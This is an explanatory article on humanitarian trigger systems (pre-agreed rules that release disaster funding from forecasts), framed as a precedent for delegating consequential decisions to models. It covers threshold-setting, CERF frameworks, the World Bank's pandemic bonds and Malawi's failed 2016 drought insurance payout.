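# Humanitarian trigger systems as a precedent for delegating consequential decisions to AI

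## What is a humanitarian trigger, and which decisions does it take over?

A humanitarian trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that releases money or starts relief work when stated conditions hold. The conditions are usually based on forecasts or measurements of things like a district's rainfall, a river's flow or a cyclone's track. United Nations agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent and some charities have used triggers for more than a decade to deal with droughts, floods, storms and disease outbreaks. Triggers are relevant to artificial intelligence because they are an early and unusually well documented case of organisations letting a model's output determine part of a life-and-death decision.

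Triggers are part of a wider practice called anticipatory action. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) defines it in *Anticipatory Action* as action taken before a predicted hazard to prevent or reduce harm to lives and livelihoods. Most relief starts after a shock, when agencies assess the need and donors then pay, and this delay can be deadly. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) notes that warnings came for eleven months before the UN declared famine in Somalia in July 2011. It traces anticipatory action back to the early warning systems of the 1970s and to World Bank experiments with insurance in the early 2000s.

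A trigger works only as part of a larger package, which practitioners call a framework. *Anticipatory action* (2022), a paper by OCHA staff about their first pilots, lists three components: the trigger, the activities that agencies have agreed to carry out, and the money that donors have committed beforehand. CERF (2025), the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund and the largest financier of these schemes, adds learning as a fourth. The Anticipation Hub's *Table A2. Active frameworks in 2025* (2025) defines a framework as having all its elements, including who decides what, agreed before any warning arrives. A practitioner interviewed in allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes* describes this planning as the longest part of the work.

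### From a rainfall forecast to a payment

*Anticipatory action* describes OCHA's drought trigger for Chad, which has two halves. The forecasting half runs once a month from March to June. Its data come from a forecast of total rainfall for July, August and September, which gives the probability of below-average rain in each part of the region. The index is the share of the region where that probability is at least 42.5%, and the trigger fires if the index reaches the threshold of 20%.

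In a hypothetical example, a May forecast of a 43% chance of poor rain across a quarter of the region would activate the trigger. A forecast of an 80% chance across a tenth of the region would not, even though the people in that tenth would be in much greater danger.

Forecasts tend to be less accurate further ahead, but agencies need time to buy and deliver supplies. The second half of the Chad trigger is a backstop for the forecast. In September the scheme's staff compare plant growth since April with its long-term average, and a drop to 80% of the average also counts as drought. Designers check such rules with a backtest, which runs the rule on past years to see how often it would have fired and how often it would have been right. For Chad, the forecast rule is estimated to fire one year in four and the plant growth rule one year in 4.8.

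When a trigger fires, CERF pays UN agencies, which work with local partners to hand out cash, food, animal feed or whatever else the plan lists. In November 2025 the fund had $8 million ready for drought in Chad. The decision to release money can be extremely fast. On 24 October 2025 CERF's framework for cyclones in Cuba went into effect within four minutes of the forecast reaching the framework's thresholds, and released $4 million five days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall there. Delivery is slower. OCHA's staff found that when the window for acting is about a week, bank transfers alone can delay the work, and some activities are feasible only if an agency can spend its own money first.

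### Which choices pass to the rule

Relief involves at least five decisions: whether to act, when, where, for whom, and how much to spend. A trigger is called automatic, but it takes over only some of these decisions.

The rule most fully takes over the decision whether to act, but a person approves the rule in advance. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses each CERF framework, typically for two years, which commits the fund to pay if the conditions are met. The rule also determines the timing, but only within a calendar that people wrote. The Chad trigger cannot fire in November, so a drought that became clear only then would need another source of aid.

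Designers choose the region that a framework covers, and sometimes the trigger rule then determines which areas within it receive aid. The Philippine framework for cyclones has separate triggers for three regions, so a storm's forecast path determines which of them gets help.

People still largely decide who receives help. A rainfall forecast cannot show which family will lose its crop, so OCHA's pilots have mostly picked households that were already vulnerable. *Anticipatory action* acknowledges that agencies could see who had suffered most if they waited until after the shock, but their help would come later.

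People usually settle the amount long before the forecast as well. CERF released $750,000 for each of three cholera activations in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2025. However, according to the data notes for the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action in 2025*, some frameworks have no agreed sum, and their managers decide what they can afford when the framework is activated.

The rule typically determines whether to act, when, and occasionally where. People make the other decisions, most of them months ahead, without knowing which disaster they are choosing for. In South Sudan, by contrast, OCHA judged the flood forecasts too poorly validated to support a formal trigger. Its analysts still used data to argue for early action ahead of the 2022 rains, but people decided whether to act.

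### Three things that "automated" can mean

The word "automated" covers at least three kinds of machinery, and they differ in how easily a person can check them.

A fixed rule is a written comparison, such as "pay if plant growth is at or below 80% of average", and anyone with the measurement can check the result by hand. A statistical model estimates a relationship from past records, such as how much harvests fall for each centimetre of rain lost. A person chooses the form of the relationship, the numbers are estimated from the data, and a specialist can inspect both. In a machine-learning model, an algorithm fits a far more flexible function to many examples, often with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody specifies which patterns it should use. Its accuracy can also be tested on past years, but there may be no short explanation of why it gave a particular answer.

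Most triggers combine a model, which produces an index, with a fixed rule that compares the index with a threshold. Many weather forecasts come from simulations of atmospheric physics, though, and human forecasters often help produce the final version. CERF's cyclone framework for Haiti uses the official storm track from the US National Hurricane Center, which Haiti's weather service confirms, and a rainfall forecast from a university group. A machine-learned forecast could replace one of these inputs without changing the rule's wording.

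### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever produces the index, a trigger can fail in two directions.

| | Disaster follows | No disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | Hit: aid arrives early | False alarm: agencies spend money on a disaster that does not come |
| **Trigger does not fire** | Miss: people face the disaster without early aid | Correct inaction: the money stays available |

The table simplifies, because droughts range continuously in severity. Somebody has to decide how bad a season must be to belong in the left-hand column.

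Basis risk, a term from insurance, is the chance that the index and the real loss diverge, so that the payout does not match the need. It can be high even when the forecast is perfectly accurate. A trigger tied to rainfall will miss the damage if rain falls as predicted but locusts eat the crop, and it may raise a false alarm in a dry season that does little harm because the district has good wells.

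### Where to put the threshold

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The simplest way to choose a threshold is to compare the losses that each kind of error causes.

Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that early action averts if the disaster comes, and *p* the probability of the disaster. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. It averts *L* only if the disaster comes, so its expected benefit is *p* × *L*. Acting is worthwhile when

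*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose acting costs 100 and averts a loss of 400. The threshold is then 100/400, or 25%. At a 30% chance of disaster, the expected benefit is 120, which is more than the cost. At 20%, it is 80, so it is better to keep the money.

The same threshold can be expressed as a comparison of two errors, false alarms and misses. A false alarm wastes 100. A miss saves the 100 that acting would have cost but allows 400 of losses that acting would have prevented, so it is 300 worse than acting. Choosing 25% therefore means judging a miss to be three times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who chose 50% would be judging the errors equally bad, and one who chose 10% would be judging a miss nine times as bad.

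No meteorologist can supply that ratio. The 400 has to add up things like lost goats, interrupted schooling and perhaps deaths, and it is families who suffer these losses after a miss, while the donor pays for a false alarm. According to *Anticipatory action*, a trigger's parameters reflect its designers' aversion to risk and the kind of error they would rather avoid, and designers should put those trade-offs in writing.

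It also describes ways to reduce the losses from errors, which changes the threshold. One is a "no regrets" approach, in which agencies choose aid that does some good even if the shock never comes. If aid after a false alarm in the invented example is still worth 40 to the people who receive it, the false alarm wastes 60 instead of 100, and the threshold drops to 60/(60 + 300), about 17%. Another is to split the trigger into stages, so that an early forecast triggers funding only for preparation and a later one releases the main sum.

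The formula needs the probability of the disaster itself, but forecasts often supply something else. Chad's 42.5% is the probability of below-average rain, not of hunger, so it can't be used to infer the value that OCHA put on a miss. The formula also leaves out agencies' budgets. CERF designs its frameworks for shocks that occur about once in three to five years, which limits how often it expects to pay, regardless of the formula's result in a given season.

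### A quiet season in Turkana

The formula also leaves out everything an agency spends before the forecast comes in. Labeille and Kirby describe a programme in Turkana, in northern Kenya, that would pay households ahead of a drought or flood. Eight staff of the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, spent six months studying feasibility and need, registering 1,300 households and watching the government's forecasts. The forecasts never reached the threshold, no disaster came, and no household received cash, so the programme's entire cost of roughly $112,000 went on preparation and monitoring.

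In the table's terms this was correct inaction, and the trigger worked as intended. Preparation still cost about $86 per registered household. Labeille and Kirby ask whether that money was wasted or was a reasonable premium for the option to act, and a single season cannot answer that. Suppose a trigger like this one fired once in four years, as OCHA's forecast trigger in Chad was expected to, and each season cost the same. The organisation would spend about $448,000 on preparation for every payout, or some $345 per household before anyone received any cash. That estimate is surely too high, since the register of households would not have to be rebuilt from nothing every year. But to be worthwhile, early cash must save enough over late cash to cover the years when the trigger doesn't fire as well as the payout.

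Someone also has to fund preparation in the years when the trigger doesn't fire. CERF can pay for action only after a trigger fires, and OCHA's staff report that preparation doesn't meet the criteria of many other humanitarian funds either.

### How much money moves this way

Anticipatory action is growing fast from a very small base. The Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 262 active frameworks in 2025, up from 154 the year before. Agencies activated frameworks 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million. The figure of 9.6 million people calls for some caution because the Hub's counts include people reached by early warnings, whom some organisations would not regard as recipients of aid. Including them can make a large difference. The UN World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action Year in Focus 2025* (2026) reports anticipatory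 assistance for more than 1.2 million people and warnings for over 15 million.

Published figures for trigger systems' share of all humanitarian funding also differ. Labeille and Kirby put it at less than half a percent. Others say less than 1%, including the director of ALNAP, a network that studies humanitarian performance, who spoke at a June 2026 briefing (UN Transcripts, *Evidence in an Era of Change*, 2026). The two figures are compatible, and they probably differ because they count different money. Total humanitarian funding in 2025 was $33 billion, according to the briefing. The $120 million that agencies released that year is about 0.36% of that, which fits the lower figure. Counting all the money that stands ready, whether or not a trigger fires, gives a higher figure.

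Development Initiatives' *Pre-arranged finance for anticipatory action* reports that frameworks had $305 million available in 2023, or 0.7% of humanitarian assistance, but released $198 million, which works out to about 0.45% of the same total. In the same publication, Lydia Poole of the Centre for Disaster Protection puts the 2023 share at just below 1%. Both dollar amounts are "fuel" money, the field's term for funds that carry out the agreed actions. "Build" money, which sets up and maintains frameworks, is a separate category, and the $112,000 in Turkana seems to belong there.

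Anticipatory funding can also rise as a share of humanitarian funding because the total falls. The total fell from $47 billion in 2023 to $33 billion in 2025, so a sum that stayed the same would have grown by about two fifths as a share. In 2024 a group of donors and agencies called on donors to put at least 5% of their humanitarian budgets into acting ahead of shocks. Germany had already reached 5% in 2023, but an evaluation by GPPi, a Berlin policy institute, found that after budget cuts the same percentage meant roughly half as much money. Research cited by Development Initiatives found that about 20% of humanitarian responses between 2014 and 2017 dealt with crises that agencies could have anticipated, so anticipatory funding could grow many times over and most relief would still come after the event.

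## What does binding oneself to a trigger gain, and what does it cost?

Advocates of triggers usually begin with Somalia in 2011, where donors and agencies largely failed to mobilise despite eleven months of warnings before the UN declared famine. Labeille and Kirby cite a UN finding that the delay contributed to the deaths of nearly 260,000 people, half of them children under five.

Under the international scale the UN uses, an area is in famine only when, among other conditions, at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. Donors who wait for the declaration therefore release money only after someone has measured deaths at that rate. A trigger based on failed rains or rising food prices could have released money months earlier. It would not have solved everything, because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the worst-hit area and had barred several aid agencies from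 it.

### Why people wait

In the earlier example, where acting costs 100 and averts a loss of 400, the agency's threshold is 25% because a miss is three times as bad for it as a false alarm. The official who signs the payment may weigh these errors differently. If the official acts and no disaster comes, auditors can ask why this official sent aid to people who turned out not to need it. If the official waits and a disaster comes, the official is one of many who waited. Suppose a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss for the official's career. The official's own threshold is then 75%, so at any forecast between 25% and 75% the official will want to wait when the agency would want to act.

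Waiting can also be the right decision, because forecasts improve. Suppose the agency will know for certain in a month whether the disaster is coming, but late aid would avert only 200 of the 400. At a probability *p*, acting now is worth 400*p* − 100. Waiting is worth *p* × (200 − 100), or 100*p*, because the agency then pays only if the disaster is coming. Acting now is better only if *p* is above one third, so at a 30% chance the agency should wait. Designers can do this calculation in advance and write the higher threshold into the rule. An official who decides afresh every month can always argue for one more forecast, and others will find it hard to tell whether the argument is good.

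Donors have their own reasons to hold back. In *Dull Disasters?* (2016), Daniel Clarke and Stefan Dercon compare the usual way of financing relief to a begging bowl, which governments and agencies pass round after a disaster. Donors reasonably want proof of need, because an agency competing for funds can gain by exaggerating. But the most convincing proof of a famine comes only once the famine has begun. Each donor can also hope that another will pay first. Clarke and Dercon propose that governments and donors agree on the plan, the decision rule and the money before a disaster, which would make the response routine, or "dull".

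Economists call part of this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan today can include a later step that the planner will not want to carry out when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, it makes sense to defend them. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build. The government makes a reasonable choice at each point but ends up worse off than if it had been able to bind itself.

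Kydland and Prescott's argument depends on what other people expect, so it fits some emergency decisions better than others. It closely fits the reporting of new diseases. Other governments want a country that finds a dangerous new virus to report it immediately, but once it has, they want to close their borders to it. A country that expects this has a reason to stay quiet. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, give the example of South Africa, which suffered for being the first to report the omicron variant of COVID-19. They suggest that agreeing rules for travel restrictions in advance could reduce knee-jerk reactions. Predictable funding could also help by giving countries a reason to look for outbreaks and agencies a reason to keep their plans up to date.

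The official who waits for one more forecast has a simpler problem, which is that their personal incentives conflict with the institution's. A binding rule can help with both problems, because people agree to it before they know which country will need the money and before any official has a particular payment to defend. Madhav and colleagues call the benefits speed and insulation from political pressure. However, a binding rule also prevents officials from setting it aside when they have good reasons to do so.

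### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

The World Bank learned how expensive that can be from its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. It launched the facility in 2016, after donors had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa, and closed it in 2021. The facility had two parts, which the Bank called windows. Fixed conditions determined payments from the insurance window, while a committee decided on payments from the cash window.

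The Bank arranged the insurance in July 2017 through bonds and similar contracts called swaps. Investors who bought the bonds received interest and would get all their capital back when the bonds matured in July 2020, unless an outbreak met the conditions. In that case, some or all of the capital would go to the world's poorest countries. Donors paid the premiums, and the cover totalled $425 million.

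According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), COVID-19 had to meet all of these conditions:

- **Cases:** a running total of at least 250.
- **Deaths:** at least 250 in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank, which include middle-income countries such as China as well as the poorest.
- **Time:** at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak.
- **Confirmation:** confirmed cases had to make up more than 20% of all cases.
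- **Spread:** more than one country affected, each with at least 20 deaths.
- **Growth:** cases in the Bank's borrowing countries had to be growing exponentially, as judged by AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company that acted as independent calculator.

Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *The devil's in the detail* that the insurance would pay $45 million for Ebola once there were 250 officially confirmed deaths, provided that at least 20 people had died in a second country. In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak in the east of the country. It had killed 1,700 people by late July 2019, almost seven times the required number, and over 2,000 by its end in 2020. But the insurance paid nothing, because only four people had died in Uganda, after a family crossed the border for treatment.

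The cash window did pay, releasing $11.4 million in 2018 for an earlier Congolese outbreak and $50 million in 2019 for the larger one. The second sum was slightly more than the insurance would have paid at 250 deaths, so discretion made up for some of what the fixed rule had missed. The window's steering body included donors, international organisations and two of the poorest countries, but only Australia, Germany and Japan could vote. The Bank could transfer money within days of the body's approval, but the process was not obviously quick overall, since the $50 million came in the year after the outbreak began.

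### How long COVID-19 took to qualify

COVID-19 met every condition, but slowly. The first two dates below are based on the World Health Organization's death counts. The third is 12 weeks after 31 December 2019, when China reported the outbreak, and the rest come from the World Bank.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Deaths in China have passed 250 |
| End of February | Deaths in Iran have passed 20, so a second country qualifies |
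| 24 March | 12 weeks have passed |
| 31 March | The outbreak first satisfies the growth condition |
| 17 April | AIR Worldwide reports that COVID-19 has met all the conditions |
| 27 April | The steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The Bank has transferred all the money |

The deaths conditions held up the payout only until the end of February. The 12-week clause then added about three and a half weeks, and the growth condition added roughly the same again. AIR calculated growth from two weeks of data and published its result three days later, so it took until mid-April to confirm that the growth condition had been met on 31 March. The longest delay by far, more than five months, came after the trigger had fired.

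The World Bank defends the timing by saying that the money came early for the recipients. It says that when COVID-19 met the conditions, the poorest countries had 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. That puts the world total at about 750,000, which was the World Health Organization's count at the end of March. By 17 April the count was above 2 million. The Bank therefore seems to be using figures from the day the outbreak first met the growth condition, over two weeks before anyone could confirm that it had.

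The contract also fixed the amount, through two classes of cover the Bank had set up. All $150 million of Class B covered coronaviruses, but only 16.67% of the $275 million in Class A did, or $45.84 million. The insurance paid exactly the total, $195.84 million, an average of about $3 million for each of 64 countries.

### The critics and the reply

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, was the facility's best-known critic. She read the 386-page bond prospectus and, writing before the pandemic, called the scheme "a good deal for investors, not for global health". Investors had already received about $75.5 million in premiums, while people fighting outbreaks had received $31 million, all from the cash window. She also objected to the conditions, which in her view made the Bank wait for people to die.

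Other critics objected to particular clauses. Brim and Wenham argued in the *BMJ* in 2019 that the triggers were too complex, and the 2020 article *Consider inequality* reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance criteria. Ritchie and Plant, whom Tacheva and colleagues quote, compared the waiting time with the cost of delay. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization's estimate of the cost of an effective response rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The facility could not have paid in under 14 weeks, and by then a sum that might have contained the outbreak earlier would have covered only a fraction of the response.

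Madhav and colleagues reply that the contract did what it was written to do. They point out that the Bank explicitly designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries, so it was never meant to cover an outbreak that stayed almost entirely in Congo. They think critics should have argued with that choice instead of treating the non-payment as a malfunction. On COVID-19, they argue that no existing fund could have paid for the whole response, and that the fair test is whether the $195.84 million added to what countries already had. They wrote this for a book that the World Bank is to publish, but they also concede that the triggers fell short on simplicity and transparency and were hard to verify, especially the growth condition, which outsiders could not easily replicate.

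The reply also has a point about price, since investors had agreed to risk their money only on these conditions and would have charged more for looser ones. Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, estimated that the insurance cost donors $39 million a year in premiums and fees, against an expected payout of $20 million. If looser conditions had doubled the expected payout and investors had kept the same mark-up, the annual cost would have been $78 million, and donors with a fixed budget could have bought only half as much cover.

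By those estimates, donors were paying nearly two dollars for each dollar they could expect back. Insurers normally charge more than the expected payout because they take on risk, but this is a large margin. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the poorest countries received $195.84 million, so the investors lost money. That doesn't show the price was reasonable, since overpriced insurance can still pay out more than the premiums.

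The critics and defenders are partly answering different questions. The contract could be honoured to the letter and still be a bad way to achieve the Bank's advertised purpose of stopping outbreaks from becoming pandemics. Waiting for 20 deaths in a second country makes sense for an insurer that wants to pay only for large epidemics, but much less sense for someone trying to contain one.

### Which faults came from the commitment itself?

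We can separate the faults by asking whether a different but equally binding rule would have avoided them. Such a rule would clearly have avoided the 12-week wait. African Risk Capacity, a disaster insurer set up by the African Union, has a policy for Senegal that is based on laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola and related viruses and is meant to pay in the earliest stages of an epidemic. But early case counts are unreliable, so such a rule will sometimes pay for an outbreak that would have ended on its own.

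The second-country condition was also a choice. A rule without it would have been just as visible to investors and would have paid out for Congo, but at a higher premium. Madhav and colleagues think the growth condition may have arisen because investors wanted evidence that an epidemic was still getting worse and that the money would still be useful when it arrived. If so, the fault came from selling the risk to outsiders who had to be convinced, not from deciding in advance. CERF's frameworks commit the fund's own money, so it has no bondholders to satisfy when it sets a threshold.

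By contrast, the transfers were slow because the Bank had settled too little beforehand. It had agreed on the conditions and the maximum sum, but the steering body still had to decide how much each country would get. Madhav and colleagues say that future schemes should be more open about their rules for dividing the money. Humanitarian frameworks like OCHA's also fix the activities in advance. Doing that for 64 countries and six groups of viruses would have taken a huge amount of work, but not doing it contributed to the five-month delay after April 2020.

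No choice of conditions could have removed the scheme's rigidity. By mid-2019 everyone could see that the Ebola outbreak was severe and that the insurance would probably not pay, but changing the terms then would have meant taking money from investors who had bought a different contract. An insurer can decide to pay anyway, as African Risk Capacity did for Malawi after revising its drought model, but bondholders have no reason to do so. The scheme also depended on this rigidity, because investors would have charged far more or stayed away if donors could have loosened the conditions whenever an outbreak looked bad.

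The cash window was a sensible response to this, and Madhav and colleagues count it among the facility's successes. But a pool of money that a committee controls brings back some of the unpredictability that binding was supposed to remove. Their example is the First Response Fund, a $500 million fund for vaccines run by the vaccine alliance Gavi. It relies on emergency declarations and expert assessments, and a committee makes the final decision, so countries may find it hard to predict which outbreaks will qualify and to plan around the money. A cash window's value also depends on how well its committee decides, which is an empirical question.

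### The 2026 El Niño

The 2026 El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, was a large test of pre-arranged funding. Forecasters predicted it months ahead. On 13 July, the UN's relief chief announced that CERF was ready to release up to $100 million and had already allocated over $20 million for anticipatory action in six countries (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action*).

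In Honduras, a forecast triggered a binding plan early, but the plan covered only a small share of the people who later needed help. *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, reports that the forecast in March triggered a $4 million plan to protect up to 65,000 people in two departments, months before the spring crop failed almost completely across the country's Dry Corridor. By August the government had declared an emergency in 75 municipalities. In late September the government and the UN appealed for $60 million to help 538,000 people in 103 municipalities, according to *Honduras Seeks US$60 Million as Drought Threatens 708,000 People* (Silva Santos, 2026).

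The early plan therefore covered at most about 12% of the people in the later appeal, and an even smaller share of those going hungry nationwide. The IPC, the international system for classifying food crises, estimated in *Honduras actualización de análisis debido a efectos de la sequia* (2026) that 1.88 million Hondurans would be in crisis or worse between August and October. The national comparison is a bit unfair, since the IPC also blames fuel and food prices, and many of those people live outside the two departments. But even a perfectly timed trigger can protect only the people its funding covers.

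Money that depended on new decisions arrived more slowly. In June the UN's food and agriculture agency (FAO) and the World Food Programme appealed for $202 million for early action. FAO's *Bracing for El Niño* describes the appeal as protecting 8.8 million people in 22 countries. By 25 September, 14 weeks later, the agencies had about $40 million, according to Roberts. Roberts adds that the 22 countries did not include Nicaragua, which lies in the same drought-stricken corridor as Honduras.

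On 21 October Fletcher released over $50 million more from CERF for 11 countries. allAfrica's *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño* (2026) reports his warning that the next two weeks would be critical. The announcement did not specify how much of the money was released by agreed triggers and how much at Fletcher's discretion, so the release can't simply be counted as a success for pre-commitment. It also came late for some places, such as southern Africa, where two weeks is not much time for the priority tasks of delivering seeds and protecting livestock. In *El Niño and humanitarian action* (2026), Saulo, the head of the World Meteorological Organization, said the same day that the window for preparing was still open in many regions but would not stay open indefinitely.

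This El Niño also exposed a limit of any rule based on past years. Forecasts showed the tropical Pacific reaching as much as 3.8°C above average between November and January, while earlier severe El Niños had reached about 3°C. Saulo described the event as off the charts that forecasters had used for four decades. A backtest over those decades can show when a drought trigger would have fired. But it includes no season like this one, so it can't show whether a payment sized for a typical bad year would be enough.

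### Frameworks that have never fired

In Honduras the trigger, money and plan all worked together, but that doesn't always happen. CARE International's *The Gap Between Building Anticipatory Action Frameworks and Their Activation* (2026) collected data on 31 frameworks from 24 respondents and found that 16 had never been activated. CARE also cites a survey of Asia and the Pacific in which 62% of 137 frameworks had never been activated.

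These numbers are less bad than they sound. The Asian total includes 53 frameworks that were still under development, and 11 of the 25 active ones in CARE's own survey were only completed in 2025. A trigger designed to fire once in four years has a 75% chance of not firing in its first year and a 56% chance of not firing in its first two. If all 31 frameworks had such triggers and were a little over two years old, about half would never have fired even if everything worked. CARE found that most activations came within a year of a framework's completion, and it suspects that readiness fades once the initial funding runs out. That may be true, but the youngest frameworks have not yet had a second year in which to fire.

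Practitioners most often blamed poorly suited triggers and the lack of money at the right moment. Many charities receive a grant to build a framework over one to three years, with no money set aside to carry out the plan. In those cases nobody has really committed to acting, because the charity must still look for funds when a forecast reaches the threshold. The Red Cross and Red Crescent have a fuller arrangement, which pays for stocks and training as well as the response, but it usually caps the number of activations. Cameroon's cholera plan, for example, can be activated only twice in five years, so the response to a third outbreak in that period would need money from elsewhere.

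Even a funded commitment can fail if another institution has to approve it. In Ethiopia in 2024, forecasts repeatedly met the flood triggers in a World Food Programme framework, but national authorities refused to validate the activation because the forecasts conflicted with the government's own data. CARE International does not report whose forecast was right, so it isn't clear whether the refusal prevented a false alarm or caused a miss. Malawi avoids such disputes by using only triggers that its national agencies can monitor with their own data, but this means ignoring potentially better forecasts from abroad.

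A cyclone trigger in Madagascar failed in a more ordinary way and was fixed quickly. The Red Cross and its partners completed a cyclone framework there in October 2025. Cyclone Fytia struck nine regions at the end of January 2026, but it had intensified so fast that it never met the triggers, and no early aid went out. The Red Cross and the government's disaster agency immediately reviewed the thresholds and changed the framework. When Cyclone Gezani approached, the revised trigger fired before the storm hit on 10 February. The designers could change the framework in under two weeks because they needed only each other's agreement, whereas the World Bank would have needed the consent of its bondholders.

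## What happens when the index misses the suffering it stands for?

Malawi's drought insurance took far longer to correct than Madagascar's cyclone trigger. It missed a much larger disaster in 2016, and the insurer and the government took seven months to agree on what had gone wrong. Evaluators could later only partly confirm their explanation.

Malawi bought its first policy from African Risk Capacity, the African Union's disaster insurer, for the 2015/16 growing season, at a premium of about $4.7 million. *The wrong model for resilience*, a report by Reeves (2017) for the charity ActionAid, describes the terms. The policy would pay if the insurer's model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and that the response would cost more than $58.58 million. Under the plan's assumptions, this would happen about once in five years, and the policy would pay at most $30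 million.

### From satellite rainfall to a payout

African Risk Capacity's *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* describes the model, Africa RiskView, as a chain of four calculations. With Malawi's settings for 2015/16, they worked like this:

1. **Rainfall.** Satellite data give an estimate of the rain in each district for every ten-day period.
2. **Crop stress.** The model assumes that farmers sow maize once 20 mm of rain has fallen in ten days. From then on it compares the available water with what maize needs at each stage of growth, and carries up to 50 mm of surplus over to the next period. The result is an index, the percentage of the crop's water needs that the season met.
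3. **People affected.** The model compares each district's index with the median of the previous five seasons. If the index is lower, a profile of the local population's vulnerability gives the number of people affected.
4. **Response cost.** The model multiplies that number by $42 a person.

The contract then converts the cost into a payout. By Reeves's calculation, Malawi would get about 27 cents for every dollar above the threshold:

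*payout* = 0.27 × (*people affected* × $42 − $58.58 million), but never less than zero or more than $30 million.

At the end of the season, the model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, which implied a response cost of about $865,000. This was 1.5% of the threshold, so the policy paid nothing. A field assessment found that about 6.5 million people would be short of food. If the model had produced that number, the response cost would have been $273 million and Malawi would have received the full $30 million, which was still less than 8% of the $395 million the government said it needed.

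No step in the chain involves asking anyone whether they have enough to eat.

### April to November

The rains had started late, with long dry spells and unusual heat. Halfway through the season, the model put the number of people affected at 4 million. Several weeks of heavy rain followed, and the estimate fell by more than 99%, to 20,594. All of those people were in two central districts, but field surveys found the worst damage in the south.

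In April 2016 Malawi's president declared a state of emergency. That month the Malawian officials who worked with the model refused to sign the insurer's end-of-season report, according to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government commissioned. They and the insurer's staff visited three districts and found that conditions did not match the model's results. In May a committee of government, UN agencies and charities published the figure of 6.5 million. By July the government had raised less than a quarter of the $395 million.

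The insurer hired a researcher from a Malawian agricultural university, who studied five districts in May and surveyed farmers across the country in August and September. On 14 November the insurer announced a payout of about $8.1 million. Malawi had planned to receive the money in May and start handing out food by August, but it did not arrive until January 2017.

### The wrong maize

African Risk Capacity (2016) explained that the model had assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while farmers had been switching to a variety that takes 90. Reeves reports that the university's researchers put the share of short-season maize at 60%. Correcting the crop assumption raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million.

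A crop that needs water for a shorter time can do worse in a drought, because the timing of the rain matters as well as the amount. An invented example shows how, using 30-day periods and ignoring water stored in the soil.

| Period | Rain (mm) | 90-day maize needs | 90-day maize gets | 120-day maize needs | 120-day maize gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Days 31–60 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
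| Days 61–90 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Days 91–120 | 50 | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **220** | **200** | **120 (60%)** | **250** | **220 (88%)** |

The short-season maize flowers in the second month, after the rain has stopped, and flowering is when it needs the most water. The long-season maize flowers a month later, when the rain has come back. If the district's normal index is 80%, the first column of results shows a drought and the second shows a better season than usual. If a drought that bad affects 50,000 people in the district, the model adds $2.1 million to the national response cost under the short-season assumption and nothing under the long-season one, for the same rainfall.

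This is a specification error, a wrong assumption that was in the model from the start. The model calculated the water needs of a crop that many farmers no longer grew. The satellite data agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges, and the insurer found that the model had performed as expected given its settings.

A backtest was unlikely to catch this, because a setting that used to be true can still match the past very well. Reeves cites an interim analysis in which the insurer suggested that the mistake came from fitting the model to past droughts instead of to current farming. The government had helped make the setting outdated. Officials expected an El Niño year, so they advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize, and a subsidy programme gave free hybrid seed to about 1.8 million people. This sensible precaution against drought made the drought model less accurate, although nobody was trying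 to influence the index. The people who chose the settings either didn't know about the change or didn't see that it mattered.

### Was the engine sound?

The insurer and ActionAid agree that the crop setting was wrong but disagree about what else went wrong. African Risk Capacity concluded that its "technical engine" was robust and the customisation was at fault. The chair of its insurance company drew the lesson that national input data need closer checking, which puts much of the fault on Malawi's side. Reeves blames defects in the model, the data and the process for deciding on a payout.

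The farmer survey casts doubt on the insurer's account. A spokesperson quoted in Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds* said long-season maize had survived the drought and short-season maize had failed. But the university's report, as e-Pact describes it, found low yields in both. If so, a model that assumed everyone grew long-season maize should still have shown a serious drought, so something in the crop calculation must also have been wrong.

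Heat may well explain why the index missed the suffering. The model left out the season's actual temperatures, though hot weather makes plants and soil lose water faster. In the survey, 53% of farmers said that heat had made the dry spells worse, and the insurer's technical staff later decided that the model should include temperature. The model also treated a given water shortage as equally harmful at every stage of growth, although a shortage at flowering can ruin the crop.

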